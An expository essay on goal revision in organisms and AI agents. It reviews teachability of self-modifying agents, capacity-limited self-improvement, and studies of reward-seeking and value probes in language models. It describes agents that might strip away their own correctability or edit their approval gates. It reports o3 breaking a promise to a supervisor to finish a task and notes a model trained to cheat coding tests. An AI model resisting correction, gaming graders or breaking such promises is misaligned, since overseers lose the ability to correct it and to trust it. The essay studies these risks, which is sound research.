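Some AI systems change what they pursue while running on ordinary computers. An agent that rewrites its evaluation routine is executing a program on its inputs, and so is an agent whose accumulated memories change its behaviour. If revising a goal required a non-algorithmic process, such systems could not exist. Their existence does not show that organisms revise their goals in the same way, since different mechanisms can produce similar changes.

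Defenders of the argument answer that these goals do not belong to the systems. According to Jaeger and colleagues, an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance, even when it learns without labelled examples, because a programmer has at least indirectly supplied its frame. They also hold that only a system that can perish can have real motivation. Jaeger had already argued in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that artificial "agents" are not, and won't be, proper agents.

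The hyperagents partly support this answer, because they could not change their evaluator. But nothing about computation prevented the researchers from making the evaluator editable too. The point about perishing is about what a system depends on, so it would apply equally to a non-algorithmic machine that had nothing to lose.

Algorithms, as abstract procedures, live in small worlds by definition, but it is less clear that a computer with a camera and a network connection does. Its inputs arrive in a fixed format, as strings of bits, yet they can concern things its programmers never considered. An animal's nerves also carry only a few standard kinds of signal. Cariani gives the example of a Geiger counter, which turns radiation into clicks, so that people can detect something inaudible without any change to their ears. A software agent could similarly extend what it perceives by connecting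 itself to a new instrument, even if the format of its inputs stayed the same.

### Coherence instead of prediction

Gaveau and colleagues still saw a role for mathematics in the study of organisms. They proposed that a theory should explain how a system stays coherent, and expected this to need new mathematics. Coherence in a physical system is the counterpart of consistency in a formal one, but conflict affects the two kinds of system differently. A formal system is inconsistent if it yields a contradiction, which in standard logic makes every statement provable. A robot that receives the commands "turn left" and "turn right" at once, however, will still do something, even if it is the wrong thing. A person can have conflicting goals for years and have to choose between them only when a decision depends on it.

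An organism can also be incoherent in many ways, for example if opposing muscles pull at once or two needs keep interrupting each other. The theory would explain how the organism prevents such conflicts or recovers from them. Gaveau and colleagues had no working definition of coherence but conjectured that it would depend on the organism's value system.

The impossibility of listing every possibility is less of a problem for this aim. A biologist might explain how an animal settles conflicts between hunger and fear without listing every food and danger it might meet. The explanation would still have to be testable, for instance by predicting which injuries would stop the animal from settling these conflicts.

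## Theories that put internal organisation before behaviour

A theory of how an organism stays coherent must represent what keeps it coherent. Gaveau and colleagues attribute coherence mainly to the value system, which evaluates outcomes and biases later actions. If theorists cannot find a richer formalism for behaviour, the value system becomes the theory's primary object, and behavioural units such as food-seeking become by-products.

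### Behaviour as a by-product

Gaveau and colleagues propose judging actions by their "felicity", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Austin. Unlike grammaticality, which depends only on a sentence's words, felicity depends on what a sequence of actions does for the organism, as measured by the organism's own value system. In their sketch of warning neurons, a sequence is felicitous if it returns the neurons' firing to its baseline. A hungry animal that finds food therefore acts felicitously, but one that eats by chance while its neurons are already firing at baseline does not. Felicity differs from food-seeking in the ordinary sense, because an animal that searches all afternoon and finds nothing was still seeking food.

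When an animal is about to repeat an action that ended badly, the value system can also produce an unpleasant signal in place of the bad outcome, so the animal can change course without getting hurt. If these forecasts are often wrong, the value system has to revise itself. It also influences what the animal learns and remembers, since memory is limited. The standard for coherence therefore changes along with the animal, which makes coherence a "moving target".

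According to the 1994 report, evaluation both defines and maintains coherence. This is close to circular, because a value system that rated everything as good would make any organism coherent. The basic goal of self-maintenance provides some independent check, since an organism whose value system rated starvation as good would soon die, but it provides none for conflicts that do not threaten survival.

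A theory can give behaviour this secondary place without claiming that behaviour is poor evidence or that it does not matter. In weather forecasting, for example, a program calculates pressure, temperature, wind and moisture at points on a grid. It needs no variable for "storm", because forecasters can recognise storms in its output, so "storm" is not a basic term of the theory. But a storm is still good evidence about the pressure around it, and it can still damage houses.

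The 1994 report makes the claim about basic terms. It also gives reasons to distrust behaviour as evidence, since observers attribute their own intentions to the animal. It does not claim that behaviour is unimportant, because an animal has to move to get the food that restores its energy. In such a theory, the animal's movements have many effects, but the unit "food-seeking" has none.

### Safety as teachability

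An organism's value system must remain open to correction by experience, and Wang and colleagues make a similar demand of self-modifying software agents. They argue that testing an agent's behaviour certifies only its current policy, whereas its long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce its later policies. A safe agent must therefore behave acceptably now and remain teachable. It is teachable if, after any self-modifications it is allowed to make, it can still change its hypotheses and decisions in response to new human information, such as feedback or a revised constraint.

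A teachable agent has to generalise from corrections as well as keep running an update procedure. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that it should not have deleted a customer's log files. A teachable agent becomes more careful with records in general, while a less teachable one may only add an exception for that customer.

Wang and colleagues describe the learner at any given time by a state with five parts:

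| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{H}$ | the hypotheses the agent can represent |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the algorithm by which it updates them |
| $\mathcal{M}$ | the rule by which it accepts or rejects changes to itself |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | its memory and internal state |
| $\mathcal{R}$ | what it treats as reward or utility |

They argue that current safety methods mostly act on the reward, through training on human preferences, or on the internal state, through monitoring and sandboxing. An agent that can change the other three parts may make these methods ineffective. It might discard distinctions it needs to represent consent, so that corrections about consent look like noise. It might give human feedback less weight in its updates while keeping the weight of task reward high. Or it might adopt a rule rejecting any edit that would make it easier to correct. An agent that maximises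 utility may have an incentive to make such changes, because correction can lower its expected utility. But an agent with no motive to resist correction could also lose its teachability as a side effect of becoming better at its task.

Teachability conflicts with Goertzel's "possessed" goals, which grow back after damage and resist outside changes, including justified ones. A teachable agent has to give up a goal when somebody corrects it. If the teacher is malicious or mistaken, the agent with the possessed goal is safer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that teachability is a relation between a learner, a teacher and an environment, so the definition also needs a standard for who may teach.

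The title of their paper calls safety "an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One", but this contrast depends partly on what "behavioural" means. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories in which somebody corrects it. If all corrections arrive as percepts, the policy already determines how the agent responds to them. Teachability is then part of the agent's complete input-output behaviour, though it goes beyond the behaviour that testers have observed so far.

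Retraining is different because it changes the program from outside. Suppose two programs each multiply their input by two stored numbers. The first stores 1 and 1, and the second stores 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. A trainer wants the output for the input 1 to be 0, and applies one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, with a step size of 0.001. This reduces each stored number by 0.001 times the other. The first program's numbers both become 0.999, and its output falls to 0.998. The second program's numbers become 9.9999 and 0.09, and its output falls to 0.900. The same correction has about fifty times the effect on the second program, although the two programs behaved identically before it. The trainer has to know how the programs are organised inside to predict this difference.

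### A small test of corrective leverage

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a synthetic classification task. They trained two models of the same kind, stopping one when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.40 and the other at 5.76. The two models had almost the same accuracy, at 0.917 and 0.915 on familiar data and 0.369 and 0.370 on data from a shifted distribution. But the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first model and 0.058 for the second, a sign of overfitting.

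They then gave the same limited correction to three learners and measured the improvement on separate correction data:

| Learner | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction | Gain per unit of change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 2.40 | 0.6294 | 0.0050 | 0.0796 |
| Just past the limit, at 2.56 | 0.6270 | 0.0047 | 0.0748 |
| Continued to 5.76 | 0.6199 | 0.0044 | 0.0610 |

The gain fell by about 12%, from 0.0050 ± 0.0039 for the first learner to 0.0044 ± 0.0033 for the last, and the gain per unit of change fell by about 23%. Both trends are in the predicted direction, but the effects are tiny, and the spread in the gains is several times larger than the difference between them. The researchers decided when training stopped, so neither learner modified itself. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy, and it is better read as an illustration of how one might measure teachability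 than as evidence that self-modifying agents lose it.

### When self-modification preserves the ability to learn

In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, the same three researchers prove a more precise result about agents that learn to label inputs from examples. A family of models is learnable in their sense if there is a number of examples that, for any data distribution, lets the learner get close to the best model in the family with high probability. Learning theorists call this distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning.

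Whether a family is learnable in this sense depends on its capacity. Capacity is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A family that can label a large set of inputs in any way can fit the labels it is given without learning anything general.

A self-modifying agent may move from one family to another. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every model in every family the agent can reach under its own rule for changing itself. The theorem states that $\mathcal{G}$ is learnable if and only if

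$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \quad\text{for some finite } K.$$

Both directions follow from classical results. If the capacity is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every model in $\mathcal{G}$ measured on $m$ examples differs from its true error rate by at most about $\sqrt{(K + \log(1/\delta))/m}$. The model that does best on the examples is therefore nearly the best overall.

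If the capacity is unbounded, then for any $m$ there are $2m$ inputs that $\mathcal{G}$ can label in every possible way. Suppose we label these inputs by tossing coins and show the learner $m$ examples. The learner can only guess the labels of the inputs it hasn't seen, which are at least half of the total, so on average it mislabels at least a quarter of all the inputs, even though some model in $\mathcal{G}$ labels every one correctly. This holds for any $m$, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution. The new part of the theorem is the choice of $\mathcal{G}$, which depends on how the agent changes itself.

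The paper's example is an agent that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign at most $d$ times. It can therefore give $d+1$ points any labels, but it cannot give $d+2$ points alternating labels, which would take $d+1$ sign changes, so the capacity is $d+1$. For example, a straight line can label two points in any way but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus.

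The agent can now raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility, which may depend on how well it fits its current data. Its successive families have capacities of 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each family is learnable, but their union is not if the degree can rise without limit. With 20 examples labelled by coin toss, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit every example and will still be right only half the time on new ones. If the designers cap the degree at 5, the capacity never exceeds 6. The agent can also change how it finds the coefficients without affecting the capacity, because the same polynomials remain available.

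The example also shows how excess capacity can weaken correction. If a teacher corrects the label of one point, a polynomial of very high degree can fit the new label with a narrow wiggle around that point and leave the labels it gives to nearby points unchanged.

### The two-gate rule

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes accepting a self-modification only if it passes two gates. The capacity gate requires the agent's new family of models to lie inside a fixed larger family whose capacity is at most $K(m)$, which may depend on the number of training examples, $m$. The validation gate requires the error on separate validation data to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the fixed family, and $\tau$ is the minimum reduction in true error that the designers require.

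For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1 point. If the present model has a measured error of 30%, the new one must have a measured error of at most 25%. The present model's true error is then at least 28% and the new model's is at most 27%, so the true error falls by at least 1 point. This also limits the number of changes. If an agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best model in the fixed family has a true error of 10%, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

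The agent can reuse the same validation data because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole fixed family. This would fail if somebody chose the family or the thresholds after looking at those data. Limiting the capacity of each new family separately would not be enough. A family with a single model has zero capacity, but if the agent can reach enough of these families, their models together may label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way.

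The theorems assume that all examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the training and validation data are independent of each other, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Real-world agents often violate the first assumption because their actions affect which data they receive. The theorems concern the number of examples, not the computing time. Each covers only one kind of change, so an agent that changes several parts of itself needs a limit on everything those changes could produce together.

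Bounded capacity is less closely related to teachability than the two papers may suggest. Large neural networks often learn well, although worst-case theory gives no useful guarantee that they will. Even with polynomials of unlimited degree, a learner that penalises high degrees can eventually do about as well as any given polynomial, although the number of examples it needs depends on the polynomial. Conversely, a family with a single model is trivially learnable, because that model is also the best in the family. An agent that shrank its family to one model would satisfy the theorem, but nobody could teach it anything. Wang and colleagues therefore also want to require a minimum level of corrective leverage.

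Goals play only a small part in the theorem, which defines the learner's state as the update algorithm, the representation, the architecture, the computing substrate and the rule for approving changes. Utility helps determine which changes the agent makes, but the theorem doesn't establish whether those changes preserve the utility function.

Both papers note that an agent might edit the gates. Designers can place the gates beyond its reach, for example in hardware or an external approval system, or require every change to the gates to preserve the same limit on capacity. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* does not claim to solve the resulting regress. In practice, an agent's teachability may therefore depend partly on something outside the agent, as the hyperagents' standard of success did.

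### Separating aims that produce the same conduct

Researchers can use language models to test whether anyone can identify a system's values when its ordinary behaviour does not reveal them. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that aims to do what its developers intend will act the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

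In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task regardless of the consequences, and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

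In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. These were the rates of broken promises:

| Version | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
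|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of the run and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's average influence grew compared with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, while the relative influence of those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

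The researchers gave each copy two opposing preferences because, when the documents had described only one party's preference, models had inferred that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that European law supposedly required, because it inferred that the leadership approved of the law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing version appeared to slightly favour the grader. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's tendency to favour the grader. That is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but someone testing a model with unknown aims could not tell such a case from a real preference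 for the grader. The method did better on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding choice, the average influence of beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

This design avoids much of the trouble with inferring goals from behaviour. Many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions, but here the experimenters set the relevant beliefs themselves. They still had to choose which parties to compare, so they could have missed a stronger influence. In the early version, both sets of invented documents had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. If the method finds nothing, the model may not have absorbed the documents. A more capable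 model might also detect that somebody had planted its beliefs.

The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim that behaviour is poor evidence. The model's behaviour could distinguish the two aims, but only after a well-chosen change to its beliefs.

### Reading and altering value-like features

Researchers can also look for values in a model's internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each choose between two tasks. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. Their method comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which argues that language models develop coherent value systems without anyone designing them. Gilg and colleagues then searched for a "preference vector", a set of weights that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal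 activity while it reads the task.

On tasks not used to find the vector, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The vector also affected choices. When the researchers added it to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, they could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

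They then told Gemma to play an evil character. Harmful tasks had scored 4.52 points below harmless ones on the vector with the model's normal character, but scored 1.15 points above them with the evil one. With a comparison method that used only another program's representation of the text, the gap went from −3.23 to −1.01, so it stayed negative. The vector therefore seems to track how good a task is by the standards of whatever character the model is playing. In this respect it resembles the 1994 value system, which evaluates outcomes without storing a list of approved behaviours.

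The vector does not show what the model's own values are, if it has any apart from the characters it plays. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences behind all the characters. The characters also share the vector only in part, since its predictions for the evil character correlated at 0.24 with that character's utilities. A safety monitor that relied on such a vector could misread a model that had changed character, because the same internal signal would stand for different preferences.

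In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared values that a model expresses by default with values it expresses because a prompt tells it to. For each of ten values, such as benevolence and power, they took the model's average internal activity in answers that expressed the value and subtracted its average in answers that did not. Adding the resulting vector to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answers to a questionnaire designed to measure human values. Averaged over five languages, the default vectors raised the scores for the target values by 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and the prompted vectors raised them by 2.21.

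The two kinds of vector overlap. When the researchers removed from the default vectors the part they shared with the prompted vectors, the effect fell to 0.47, and in Korean the remaining part lowered the scores. When they instead removed the shared part from the prompted vectors, the effect was still 1.62. Much of what distinguished the prompted vectors was a general tendency to follow instructions. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening this tendency raised the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark. A vector found by prompting a model to express a value may therefore also capture this tendency to follow instructions.

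*BACH-V* (2026) reports that detectors for particular values respond to abstract discussions of a value and to concrete decisions that involve it. Changing the detected features also altered how models judged events and what they decided, although one polarised pattern resisted the changes. Asking models about their values is less informative. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports that values inferred from models' answers, or from the probabilities of possible answers, usually correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with how the models rated actions.

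### Are internal descriptions any better?

Gaveau and colleagues rejected mathematical definitions of behavioural units partly because they depend on the observer's model. Internal descriptions may have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One function was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two procedures for calculating it, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", have different intermediate steps. The researchers found many parts of a single network that each reproduced its output perfectly, and several ways to interpret the same part. More than one procedure also passed the standard test, in which researchers alter an intermediate step and check that the network's output changes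 as the procedure predicts.

These networks were tiny, and nobody knows how far the result extends to large ones. But the result undermines the idea that internal organisation deserves priority because it has a single correct description. Gaveau and colleagues expect an organism to need several descriptions, and they expect that there is no most detailed description from which all the others can be built, so they do not rely on this idea.

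Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation need only predict the system or help people to control it. By this standard, an engineer can use either account of "exclusive or" as long as both give the right answers. However, a biologist could defend behavioural units in the same way, since a program that divides a mouse's movements into 12 units may be useful even if another finds 24. An internal description therefore deserves priority only where it predicts something that a behavioural one does not. The two multiplying programs are such a case, because only their stored numbers show how far a correction will move them.

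A second objection is that researchers check internal descriptions against conduct anyway. Gilg and colleagues calculated utilities from a model's choices, and Wang and colleagues measured teachability by accuracy after a correction. But evidence for a theory need not be stated in the theory's basic terms. Physicists learn about electrons from tracks in detectors, though "track" is not a basic term of their theory. The check would be circular if researchers tested a description only on the conduct they had used to construct it, but Gilg and colleagues also tested their vector on unfamiliar topics and different characters.

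The most practical objection is that agents do harm through their conduct. If an agent breaks a promise or deletes a customer's files, the person affected is harmed however the agent is organised internally. This objection would refute the claim that behaviour does not matter, but none of these theories includes that claim. Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on an agent's actions are often the safest immediate defence. They also want evidence about its internal organisation, because such limits do not show whether people will be able to correct the agent after it has changed.

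The value of this extra evidence depends on the system. A household thermostat is safe even though nobody can teach it anything. A software agent that stopped learning after reaching a good policy might also be safe, as long as its tasks and environment stayed the same. Teachability matters when its tasks or environment change, or when the policy was worse than its testers thought.
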